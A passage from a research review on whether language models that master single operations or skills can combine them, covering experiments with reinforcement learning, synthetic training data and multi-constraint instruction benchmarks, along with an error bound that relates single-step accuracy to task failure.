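Most of these experiments used small networks that learned one family of artificial tasks from scratch. For their equation task, Wang and colleagues instead started with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, but they still trained it on worked solutions to that task. They did not test models with 100 billion parameters or more.

By contrast, a general instruction-tuned model that receives a new compound task has usually not been trained on worked solutions to tasks of that family, though it may have been trained on the necessary operations in other settings. Training on isolated subtasks might not be enough, and a prompt that asks for steps does not add any training. The experiments show that covering the steps can be enough when the training data also shows how to chain them, but they don't show that any particular general model's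 training data does this.

Prystawski and colleagues come closest to the conditions of pretraining, because nobody marked any of their text as a reasoning step. But their training lists had the same format as the chains the model later wrote. Writers of ordinary text often leave out steps that their readers can fill in, so some of that text would resemble the incomplete solutions that did harm in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

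Reinforcement learning gives models practice with longer chains, but when the scorer checks only the final answer, the model is not given correct intermediate results. Wies and colleagues' theorem does not cover that kind of training.

The models in all these experiments also kept the whole chain in their context, so even if a step was familiar, the text before it was often new. If the layout caused failures like those on lists of 10, a harness that sends each step to a separate call might prevent them by leaving out most of that text, but none of these experiments tested separate calls.

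## Whether skill at single steps carries over to combined tasks

Most of the models in these experiments learned from complete chains. Developers often have reason to train on single operations instead, because short exercises are easier to write and score automatically. They then assume that a model that has mastered each operation can also combine them.

### Practising operations and practising whole tasks

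He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this premise directly. They represent a task as a graph. Each node is one use of an operation, and an arrow leads from one node to another if the later operation needs the earlier one's result. They distinguish three levels:

- one operation repeated in a chain, such as inserting ten numbers into a list one after another
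- a chain of different operations, such as insertions mixed with deletions
- a graph with branches that merge, where one operation needs results from several separate lines of work

The tasks use data structures, which are standard ways of organising information in a program, such as lists and trees. In a single-operation task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3 when positions are counted from 0. In a whole task, it might then have to delete the item at position 0, leaving 2, 4, 3, and insert 5 at position 1, giving 2, 5, 4, 3. Only the final list counts as the answer.

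He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, one only on single operations and the other only on whole tasks. Each copy received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The training problems started with 5 to 10 items, and a whole task that was a chain of operations had as many operations as starting items. The test problems started with up to 30 items.

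The copy trained on single operations usually got better at them, but it improved only slightly on whole tasks that repeated one operation, and hardly at all on those that alternated insertions and deletions. The copy trained on whole tasks got clearly better at them, and it did about as well on single operations as the copy trained only on those. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same asymmetry on mixed chains.

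The comparison is not entirely even. Both copies had the same number of training updates, but the copy trained on whole tasks carried out several times as many operations, because each task contains five to ten. It also worked on larger structures. A task that starts with ten items and makes ten insertions ends by inserting into a list of 19, while the other copy never trained on more than ten items. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, though, because accuracy on single operations fell much less than accuracy on whole tasks as the problems grew.

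The models also did each whole task in one response. If a harness sent each operation to a separate call, each call would require only the skill that single-operation training had improved. The experiment is therefore evidence about models that chain operations themselves, and it doesn't show that single-operation training is useless when a developer's software does the chaining.

Training on whole tasks also has limits. After training on binary search trees, which keep numbers in order, the model improved only a little at building a version for points in a plane. That version requires splitting points along one dimension, which the training had not included. Training directly on the new task helped much more.

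### How a high score on single steps can hide a likely failure

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound that also applies when each step has its own call. Call an operation together with its input a situation, such as "delete 2 from this tree". Let $q(c)$ be the share of single-step training exercises that present situation $c$, and let $e(c)$ be the probability that the model gets it wrong. The model's average error on single steps is

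$$\epsilon = \sum_c q(c)\,e(c).$$

Now consider a task with $T$ steps. Let $\mu_t(c)$ be the probability that step $t$ presents situation $c$, given that the model has made no mistake so far. A model that fails the task must have made a first mistake at some step. The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum of the error probabilities of the steps:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_c \mu_t(c)\,e(c) = \sum_c \left[\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}\right] q(c)\,e(c).$$

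The right-hand side only multiplies and divides by $q(c)$. The quantity in brackets compares how many times the task presents a situation with how common that situation was in training. Its largest value over all situations is the coverage factor, $C_T(q)$. Putting this largest value in place of every bracket gives

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T(q)\,\epsilon.$$

The coverage factor is at least $T$. Each step presents one situation, so the average of the bracketed quantities, weighted by $q(c)$, is exactly $T$, and the largest of them can't be below the average. The factor equals $T$ only if the task presents situations in the same proportions as training did. If a situation is common in the task but rare in training, the factor is larger, possibly much larger.

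For example, suppose that situation B makes up 1% of the training exercises, and that the model gets it wrong 10% of the time but makes no mistakes elsewhere. Its average error is $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, so it scores 99.9% on a test of single steps drawn from the same distribution as its training exercises. The table shows results for ten-step tasks, assuming that errors are independent and any other steps follow the training distribution.

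| How often the task presents B | Coverage factor | Bound on failure | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1% of steps, as in training | 10 | 1% | About 1% |
| Exactly once | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| At all ten steps | 1,000 | 100% | 65% |

The last figure is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. The model has the same 99.9% accuracy on single steps in every row, so a developer who knows only that score can't tell whether the model will fail one task in a hundred or two in three. A separate test on B would reveal the problem, but the developer would first have to suspect that B matters.

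The 65% failure rate assumes that errors on B are independent. Suppose instead that B comes in ten equally common versions and that the model always gets one of them wrong, so its error rate on B is still 10%. If each task uses the same version throughout, the model fails only 10% of the tasks that present B ten times. Other patterns of error could push the failure rate above 65%. He et al. construct an extreme case in which a model has to insert the numbers from 1 to $T$ and makes a mistake only on the last insertion. With 100 insertions, it would be 99% accurate on single steps but would fail the task every time.

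The bound also assumes that the model's chance of a mistake depends only on the operation and its input, not on the surrounding text. He and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the bound optimistic, because a long prompt can itself cause mistakes. A harness that makes separate calls comes closer to meeting the assumption.

The bound also requires every situation in the task to have a nonzero probability in training. He and colleagues' longer tests do not meet this condition. Their single-operation training stops at lists of ten items, so a list of 25 has probability zero, and the bound gives no guarantee for an insertion into it. The bound shows how single-step training could miss what a task requires, but it doesn't predict the accuracies He and colleagues measured.

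The number of steps does not matter when inferring single-step accuracy from whole-task accuracy. If a wrong first step always ruins the task, a model that completes 95% of tasks must get at least 95% of first steps right. This applies only to operations that resemble the first steps of the training tasks and occur in roughly the same proportions, but it helps to explain how practice on whole tasks can improve single operations.

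### Why merging branches creates new situations

To test branches that merge, He and colleagues asked models to build a segment tree, which stores summaries of a list and of its parts. Each summary includes the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. For the list 3, −2, 4, 1, the model summarises each half and merges the summaries. The largest sum is 3 in the left half and 5 in the right half, but 6 for the whole list, from all four numbers. The model can find this when it merges because each summary also records the largest sum of a run that reaches the middle of the list, and these sums, 1 on the left and 5 on the right, add up to 6.

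After the first split, the model can correctly work on either half next. Exercises on a single operation never offer this choice, so a situation with two different operations available has probability zero in that kind of training. The bound then no longer applies, and a model could perform each operation perfectly on its own and still fail every task of this kind.

Training can include the merge as an exercise that presents two summaries side by side. But in the whole task, the model may have written the left summary long before and then worked through the entire right half, so it has to find the earlier result again and combine it with the later one. In a simple chain, it always needs the latest result. The summaries may also differ from those in the exercises, for example if the exercises used only summaries of short lists.

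The original model and both trained copies did the task's single operations almost perfectly. On the whole task, the score of the copy that had practised single operations quickly fell to almost zero as the lists grew. The copy that had practised whole tasks did much better, although its score also fell sharply. He and colleagues conclude that coordinating branches is a greater obstacle than a long chain or a change of operation.

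The number of operations could also explain much of that difference between levels. Building the tree for ten numbers takes 47 operations: ten summaries of single numbers, nine splits, nine merges and 19 steps that assemble a node. A chain for a list of ten takes ten operations. If each operation failed 1% of the time, the model would complete 90% of the chains but only 62% of the trees, even if merging were no harder than the other operations. The gap between the two copies on the tree task is better evidence, because both copies took the same test.

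A harness could fix the order of work in code, so that the model doesn't have to choose it, and pass both summaries to the call that merges them. The model would then perform one operation at a time, as in the exercises. The person or model writing the code would have to get the order right instead.

He and colleagues also ran a small pilot on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can turn a request into calls to software tools. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 requests that needed a single call and another on 300 that needed several, such as looking up the weather in several cities. The single-call copy again did poorly on requests that needed several calls, while the other copy did well on both kinds.

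This pilot is closer to practical work than the chains are, but it tests something narrower. Looking up the weather in Paris doesn't require the result for Rome, so one mistake can't affect the input to the next call. A simpler explanation of the problem is that the first copy learned to write one call and stop. If so, a harness could avoid it by splitting the request by city and asking for one call at a time.

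### A new pairing of two known operations

Zhao and colleagues, whose definition of distribution shift did not require a list of parts, reported the most striking failure to combine known operations. They built an artificial environment called DataAlchemy and trained language models in it from scratch. The models had to apply two operations in turn to a short string of letters. Rotating moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. The models wrote the result of the first operation and then the final answer.

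The models got 100% of the problems completely right on pairs of operations from training. The table shows the results on new pairs. The last two rows come from a follow-up experiment with a third operation, which reverses the string.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
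| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–reverse, reverse–shift, reverse–reverse | Shift–shift | 7% | 10% |
| Shift–reverse, reverse–shift, shift–shift | Reverse–reverse | 100% | 9% |

Even the 0.01% score was luck, because rotating and shifting give the same result for a few strings, such as ANAN, and a model that applies the wrong operation to them still gets the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to the score in the table. The 100% in the third row doesn't show understanding either, because the two operations give the same final string whichever comes first. A model could ignore the requested order, use the one it knew and still get the right answer.

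Zhao and colleagues take correct reasoning with a wrong answer as a sign that the models were copying patterns. With two operations, however, the reasoning consists of one intermediate string, so "correct reasoning" with a wrong answer means only that the model got the first operation right and the second one wrong. For example, a model trained only on rotate–shift was asked to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly rotated once to get UHFC, then shifted instead of rotating again.

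The results in the first two rows are harder to dismiss. Abedsoltan and colleagues' models failed when an operation never appeared at a certain position in the chain during training, but here training included both operations in both positions. The training data lacked variety, however. In the first row, a shift at the start was always followed by a rotation, so the rule "after a shift, rotate" fits the data as well as the right rule, "do whatever the request names". Ramesh and colleagues' models trained on so many combinations that a shortcut like this would soon have led to wrong answers.

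The experiment is also extremely small. The main tests had two operations and four possible pairs, and the follow-up also combined only two operations at a time. When a model trained on only one pair, as in the third row, every request named the same operations, so the model could learn the task without using the names.

The models quickly learned the missing combination when it made up about 0.015% of the data in further training. Zhao and colleagues call such training a patch, because it extends what the model has seen without giving it a general ability to combine operations. Another interpretation is that the models probably knew both operations already, since they needed so few examples, and had to learn only that the two could occur in this order. On either interpretation, a developer has to know which combination is missing before adding it.

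Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on two pretrained models. After fine-tuning on some of the combinations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% of the new combinations right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. In a related test, they trained both models only on problems with two operations, and both scored 0% on problems with one. This result seems to contradict He and colleagues, who found that practice on whole tasks carries over to single operations.

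The amount and variety of training probably account for much of this difference. He et al. updated an instruction-tuned model 30 times on tasks of several lengths written in ordinary English. Zhao et al. made 24,000 updates, each on 128 examples in an artificial format. That is about three million examples with exactly two operations, which could easily teach a model that every problem has two. Their result shows that narrow training can make a capable model rigid, but it is much weaker evidence about the same model before that training.

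### When the combined task needs something extra

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in mathematics, which is closer to ordinary reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems that each required one skill from a pair, then tested it on problems that required both. The model often improved greatly on the separate skills. Its accuracy on problems about rotated polygons, for example, rose almost 70 percentage points from 13%. But in nearly every case, it improved by a few points at most on the combined problems.

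One of the pairs consisted of finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial, the values at which it equals zero. The combined task was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 = (x^2+1)(x^3-1) \quad\text{and}\quad x^4 - 3x^2 - 4 = (x^2+1)(x^2-4).$$

The answer is $x^2+1$. Training on the separate skills did not improve the model's accuracy on this combination at all.

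Doing the two practised tasks in turn would not solve this problem. The first polynomial's only real root is 1, and the second's are 2 and −2. A model that compared these roots would find no match and wrongly conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. It has to adapt a method for whole numbers to polynomials, or factorise both completely. Sun and colleagues chose such problems to test whether a model could integrate skills and not merely apply one after the other. The results therefore show that practice on two skills doesn't teach a model a method that draws on both. They are weaker evidence about compound tasks that can be solved by doing the practised steps in turn.

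The two most successful pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points on the combined problems. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in these pairs with a related one, the gain shrank substantially, and replacing both often removed or reversed it. Skills seem to carry over better when they are close to what the combined problem needs, but two successful pairs are too few to establish how close they have to be.

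Chess is another combined task that requires more than its obvious parts. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the best move in a position, as judged by a chess engine. They also trained the models in two simpler skills, predicting the board after a move and predicting legal moves.

Qwen3-14B chose the best move in 20.6% of positions after training on 100,000 examples of best moves. Adding 200,000 exercises in the simpler skills raised this to 22.6%, about the same as the 22.2% it reached with 200,000 more examples of best moves. Practice on the simpler skills helped when the model trained on the target task at the same time. Learning the skills separately and combining them only when choosing a move did not produce the same gains.

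A player can know which moves are legal and what the board looks like after each one without knowing which move is best. The model also needs to judge positions, which the exercises did not teach. In both chess and the polynomial problems, a list of subtasks can look complete but leave out the hardest part.

### When one step hands its result to the next

Kim and colleagues also found that the format of a step's input can matter as much as the operation. Chess players often record a position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which describes each row with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. A row with a rook, three empty squares, a king, two empty squares and another rook becomes "r3k2r". A text diagram can show the same row with a dot for each empty square.

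Before any training on chess, Qwen3-8B scored 47.4% at predicting the next board from a diagram and 3.9% from FEN, on a measure that gives credit for each correct row. The two forms contain the same information about the pieces. A developer who tested this step only with diagrams could greatly overestimate how well the model would do if an earlier step supplied the position in FEN.

Adding steps largely solved the problem. After training on FEN alone, the model predicted the whole board correctly 61.3% of the time. When Kim and colleagues trained it to convert FEN into a diagram, make the move there and convert the result back, its accuracy was 91.2%. The longer chain gave the model more chances to make a mistake, but it replaced one awkward operation with several that the model could learn to do well.

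This is a good example of the benefit proponents of decomposition expect. It also shows that a developer has to test each step with the input that the previous step will supply. He and colleagues make a similar point about chains of different operations, where one operation may produce inputs that were rare in the exercises for the next.

### Why other experiments are more encouraging

He and colleagues cite two studies in which models did learn to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning taught models to apply one string-transforming function to the output of another. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that more data and larger models can lead to success on new combinations, provided that training covers the parts sufficiently.

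Yuan and colleagues' finding is compatible with He and colleagues' main result. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations, as it did for the copy that practised whole tasks, but the copy that failed had practised only single operations. Sun and colleagues also left every combined problem out of training. The important difference is whether a model gets any practice at combining operations, and neither of the reinforcement learning experiments with poor transfer included it.

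Differences in the variety of training data probably explain most of the apparent conflict between Redhardt and colleagues' results and those of Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues' models failed in the same way on new pairs at every size tested, from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, but a larger model can't recover information that three training pairs don't contain. Redhardt and colleagues' result depends on sufficient coverage, which is consistent with Ramesh and colleagues' success with varied combinations. Variety may not be the full explanation, since He and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues (2026) in which coverage was not always enough.

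The training method also matters. When He and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions, using the same kind of mixed chains, the supervised model did well at the lengths it had trained on but declined sharply on longer tasks. The model trained with reinforcement learning held up better. Zhao and colleagues used only supervised training, so their results may underestimate what reinforcement learning could achieve with the same operations. None of these experiments tested reinforcement learning on DataAlchemy's pairs.

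The experiments suggest that developers should mix some compound tasks into the training exercises. The exact task that the model will later face can be left out, because models in several of the experiments handled combinations they hadn't been trained on. But the compound tasks need to be varied enough that following the instructions works better than any shortcut. A developer who can't retrain the model can use software to combine the steps, but then needs to test each call to the model on the inputs that the other calls produce, in the same proportions as in the full task.

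## How instruction-tuned models handle new combinations of instructions

People who type requests into a chatbot often ask for several things at once. These requests combine in three ways:

- Several constraints apply to one response, such as "use fewer than 100 words, mention the refund twice and avoid exclamation marks".
- The model has to carry out instructions in order, such as "translate this letter into French, then summarise the translation".
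- The model has to blend several skills in one text, such as a metaphor and a valid deduction in a single sentence about sewing.

The letter is easy to split, because one call can translate it and another can summarise the translation. It isn't useful to split a single sentence between one call that writes the metaphor and another that writes the deduction. Some constraints apply to only one paragraph, while others, such as a word limit, apply to the whole response.

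### Blending skills that rarely occur together

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested how well models combine language skills, using 101 skills and 100 fairly rare topics, such as duelling. Every skill had a Wikipedia entry or listing, so each had very probably appeared in the models' training data. The researchers picked $k$ skills and a topic at random and asked for a text of at most $k-1$ sentences, so that a model could not give each skill its own sentence. GPT-4 graded the texts. For full marks, a text had to show every skill, stay on topic, make sense and respect the length limit. Models wrote three texts for each combination, and the best one counted.

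GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six. Llama-2-70B-Chat did so on 28% with two skills and 2% with three. The task is also hard for people. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to write a text that used four skills.

Much of GPT-4's decline seems to come from small errors adding up. With five skills, it earned an average of 86% of the points for skills. If it succeeded at each skill independently 86% of the time, it would succeed at all five 47% of the time, not far above the 36% of combinations on which it earned full marks.

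### Could the combinations have been in the training data?

Yu and colleagues argued that GPT-4 must have produced combinations that were new to it. They first removed 17 common skills, which left 84. These give about 31 million sets of five, or 3.1 billion combinations with the 100 topics. That number alone proves little, because RedPajama, the open web corpus they used for their estimates, has up to 50 billion sentences. They therefore also estimated how often a passage shows a given skill ($p_s$, at most 1.44%) or concerns a given topic ($p_t$, at most 0.22%). If skills and topics occur independently and the corpus has $L$ sentences, the expected number of passages with a particular combination of five skills and a topic is at most

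$$p_s^5\,p_t\,L = 0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times 5\times10^{10} \approx 0.07.$$

The corpus can therefore contain at most about 7% of the combinations. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the combinations in the hardest version of the test, which also gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned its name. Even if GPT-4 succeeded on every combination in the corpus, more than a third of its successes would be on combinations that the corpus doesn't contain. With six skills, the corpus would cover about 0.1% of combinations, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%.

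The five-skill result has little margin for error. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) estimate 11% coverage for a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, compared with RedPajama's 1.2 trillion, and note that GPT-4 may have trained on more. The six-skill result is safer because a corpus would need to be about 80 times the size of RedPajama to reach 8% coverage.

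The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because speechwriters use several rhetorical devices together and Yu and colleagues could check independence only for pairs of skills. The argument still makes it likely that GPT-4 could blend familiar skills in new ways, though unreliably, since it failed on about nine in ten of the hardest combinations.

### Practice on one skill and on several

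Zhao, Kaur and colleagues asked whether smaller models could learn to combine skills from examples. They had GPT-4 write about 25,000 texts, each using one, two or three skills, and kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. The texts with two or three skills used 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48 skills, which included logic, common sense and physical knowledge, appeared only in single-skill texts. The researchers call these 48 skills "held-out", although only their combinations were missing from the training texts.

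The table shows how often Llama-2-13B-Chat earned full marks on combinations of these 48 skills.

| Fine-tuning texts | One skill | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| One skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| One to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

Training a model on texts that combined two or three literary skills made it better at combining quite different skills. It also helped a little with combining four skills, though no training text had combined that many. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of combining. When the test drew on all 101 skills, training on a random sample of 8,000 texts with one to three skills led to a score of 30% on combining three skills, compared with 17% after training on about 10,000 texts with one or two. The gain therefore did not depend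 on having more data.

Training on single skills carried over less well. On the literary skills, Llama's score for one skill rose from 52% to 87%, but its score for two went from 17% to 15%. The score for two would have been about 76% if showing two skills together were no harder than showing each separately. But Llama's score on pairs of the other skills rose from 28% to 43%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved from 18% to 43% on pairs of literary ones. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues suggest that Mistral was already better at combining skills, so clearer use of each one helped it more.

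Since GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the tests, the models might have scored higher by imitating a style that GPT-4 rates highly. The researchers repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus, and the scores were higher but showed the same pattern. They did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

Haoran Yang and colleagues reported a similar asymmetry for instructions in *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Large Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned models on instructions that combined several sub-instructions. Training on more complex combinations improved performance on simpler ones, but training on simpler ones did not improve performance on more complex ones. He and colleagues later found much the same with data structures.

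### Is the shortage of combined examples to blame?

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, blame the training data for models' trouble with combinations. They argue that it contains plenty of examples of individual skills, but that most complex combinations are rare. Their method, STEPS, aims to fill the gap:

1. They label existing instructions with the skills that each requires.
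2. They group skills that often occur together, then group the groups, which produces a tree.
3. They choose sets of skills that are far enough apart in the tree to be informative but close enough to make sense together.
4. They have a language model write an instruction and a solution that use the whole set.

They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 4,000 such examples and tested them on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. WildBench scores can be negative. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on 4,000 examples of randomly paired skills and on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, an older dataset that they describe as single-skill.

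| Model | Before | Alpaca | Random combinations | STEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.4 | −11.4 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.2 | 5.0 | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.6 | −14.8 | 10.3 | 29.0 |

Alpaca lowered scores much more than STEPS raised them, and the gain from STEPS was less than half a point for two of the models. After training on STEPS, Mistral's score on MT-Bench, another test of answer quality, fell from 6.63 to 6.23. Random combinations also lowered every WildBench score, so combined examples don't always help.

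Wei, Du and colleagues suggest that training on many single-skill examples makes models lose the ability to handle complex requests. A simpler possible explanation is that Alpaca, a 2023 dataset with answers written by an older OpenAI model, made newer models give worse answers of every kind. The experiment changes the age, quality and number of the examples along with the number of skills, so it can't separate their effects.

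Another of their tests varies the number of skills more directly. A model trained on 4,000 single-skill instructions scored −22.75. Adding 500 two-skill examples raised the score to 23.91, while adding 500 six-skill examples instead raised it to 27.19. The researchers interpret the 47-point jump as a threshold for learning to combine skills. But such a large gain from 500 examples could also mean that the new examples had much better answers, especially since going from two skills to six added only three points.

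Newer models may have less trouble with larger combinations. Wei, Du and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks for AI agents that each combine two to seven skills. GPT-5.2 scored 8.69 out of 10 with two skills, 8.66 with six and 8.17 with seven. The researchers describe a consistent decline beyond four skills, but GPT-5.2's score barely fell until seven.

### Instructions to carry out in order

When one instruction uses the result of another, the model has to identify both operations and apply them in the right order. Xu et al. (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, found that models did reasonably well when two operations applied to different parts of the input, with larger models doing better. When the task required reasoning in sequence, models usually did badly, and greater size did not help.

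Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, used tasks from the same test suite to find out why. They wrote the operations as symbols that the models had to interpret from examples in the prompt. An asterisk before a pair of words could mean "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them could mean "swap the words", so the answer for "* Rich Humble #" would be "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each operation alone and usually a few of both together. They tested 12 open models on nine combined tasks.

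Giving the models more examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the separate operations usually lowered their accuracy. Llama-13B's average accuracy dropped by 7.5% as the number of examples for each operation rose from 2 to 30. Many wrong answers were the correct result of applying only one operation, and adding examples of that operation made the mistake more common. The models seem to have matched the request to whichever example looked similar, relying mainly on the symbols. When the combined task used different symbols, extra examples of the separate operations had little effect.

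Showing intermediate steps in the combined examples did not reliably fix this. Given "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" as its first step. The only remaining step was to swap the words, but the model also replaced them with their opposites again and answered "Respect Grow".

Liu and colleagues then labelled each example with the step it illustrated and marked the missing steps with question marks. The table gives average accuracy for four of the models, with 30 examples of each operation and two of the combination.

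| Model | Ordinary examples | With intermediate steps | With labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 56.2% | 51.2% | 58.1% |
| Mistral-8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 58.2% | 60.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Examples with labelled intermediate steps worked better than ordinary examples for 11 of the 12 models. But Llama 3.3, one of the newest and strongest models in the study, did just as well when the steps were unlabelled, so labels may be becoming less necessary.

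The researchers also prove that labels can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose each of $T$ steps uses one of $H$ possible operations, and any two operations give different answers on more than a share $\epsilon$ of inputs. A learner that knows which step each example belongs to can identify the whole chain, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

$$n = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln H + \ln\frac{T}{\delta}\right)$$

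examples of each step. With 100 operations, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 93 examples per step for a five-step task and 100 for a ten-step task. If the learner instead treats the combined task as a single unknown operation, their bound requires 261 combined examples for five steps and 491 for ten to keep the error rate below 10%. The examples of a single step are also reusable in other tasks, while examples of a particular combination are not.

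These prompts never state in words that the task has two parts. An instruction such as "Translate this letter, then summarise the translation" names both operations and their order, so models should recognise the combined task more easily. Training can also help. *Chain-of-Instructions* (2024) reports that models tuned on chained instructions handled combined instructions better than models tuned on individual ones.

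### Many constraints on one response

Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench mostly tests whether a model can follow an unfamiliar constraint. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) varied the number of constraints instead. She tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

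GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint in 64.2% of prompts, ahead of Claude 4.7 Opus at 49.6%. Even GPT-5.5 succeeded less than half the time with seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so with three or fewer. Some models lost marks for other reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, put its answer between the required tags only 47% of the time, so the scoring program sometimes scored its reasoning as well as its answer.

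Across all models, the share of individual constraints satisfied in prompts with $k$ constraints closely followed

$$0.72 \times 0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

The chance of satisfying a given constraint fell from 72% when the prompt had one constraint to 41% when it had eight. The prompts with more constraints did not use harder ones, so each constraint became harder to satisfy when others were present. The chance of satisfying all eight was 5.7%.

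Vasileva also tested whether particular constraints interfere with each other. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation between their failures was 0.067, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always fail together. Most of this correlation came from constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, a wrong sentence count breaks every constraint that uses it. Vasileva concludes that failures mainly accumulate as independent errors would, and that choosing different pairs of constraints would not prevent the collapse.

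If every model independently satisfied each constraint 41% of the time, it would satisfy all eight only 0.08% of the time, far below the observed 5.7%. The difference probably comes mostly from averaging over strong and weak models. A model that satisfies each constraint 80% of the time would satisfy all eight about 17% of the time, which raises the average even if the others almost always fail. Adding constraints could still make each one harder to satisfy, even if pairs are only weakly correlated. The fall from 72% to 41% is evidence of this effect, and the fall was steepest for constraints on structure, which a model has to track throughout a text.

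The effect of adding constraints depends on the model and on where the constraints apply. *LIFT* (2026) studied documents with separate constraints for each section. Constraints elsewhere in the document hardly affected how leading models handled a given section, but they made smaller models less reliable. Each step up in constraint density lowered GPT-5 nano's scores by 5.5% and GPT-5.5's by 1.5%.

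The evidence on whether the order of constraints matters is mixed. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most models followed constraints near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude and Gemini did better with later ones. Vasileva put the constraints in random order and found almost no effect of position, but those lists had at most 12 constraints, while the lists in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* went up to at least 20.

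A model's tendency toward common phrasing can also interfere with following a constraint. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025) describes a test in which models had to write a sentence using four given words in a specified order. The models seemed to understand the request but often failed to follow it exactly, and they sometimes wrote the same sentence for different orders. Similarly, GPT-4 tends to decode a cipher into a more probable sentence than the correct one.

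The newest multi-constraint benchmark, from *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), places one to three constraints from IFBench at different points in conversations with four to ten user messages. The final response must satisfy all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, succeeding on 48.4% of these tasks, and the average for 14 models was 25.1%.

Forgetting was not the main problem, since conversation length had no detectable effect and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%. Models satisfied only 37.5% of individual constraints on average, so some of the difficulty did not come from combining them.

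Most models passed tasks with three constraints about a third as often as tasks with one. If failures were independent, a model that passed 41% of single-constraint tasks would have passed three-constraint tasks about a sixth as often. The drop may have been smaller because Xu, Chen and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 solved it at least once in eight attempts. This filter probably removed more of the hard tasks with three constraints than of the hard tasks with one.

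A second set of tasks had requirements such as a tone or an intended audience, so language models had to judge the responses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its lead may partly reflect that it also wrote the tasks, supplied the solutions used to select them and served as one of the three judges. Neither Vasileva's tests nor ComplexIF included Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so both sets of scores may understate what the best models can now do.

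### Which of these problems splitting would remove

Failure to recognise a combination is the easiest problem to avoid. In the word-pair task, a harness could send the words to one call with examples of opposites, then the result to another with examples of swapping. Neither call would include the examples that confused the models, and the model would not have to identify the task's two parts. Khot and colleagues already use separate prompts in this way. But the program or person that writes the plan still has to recognise both operations.

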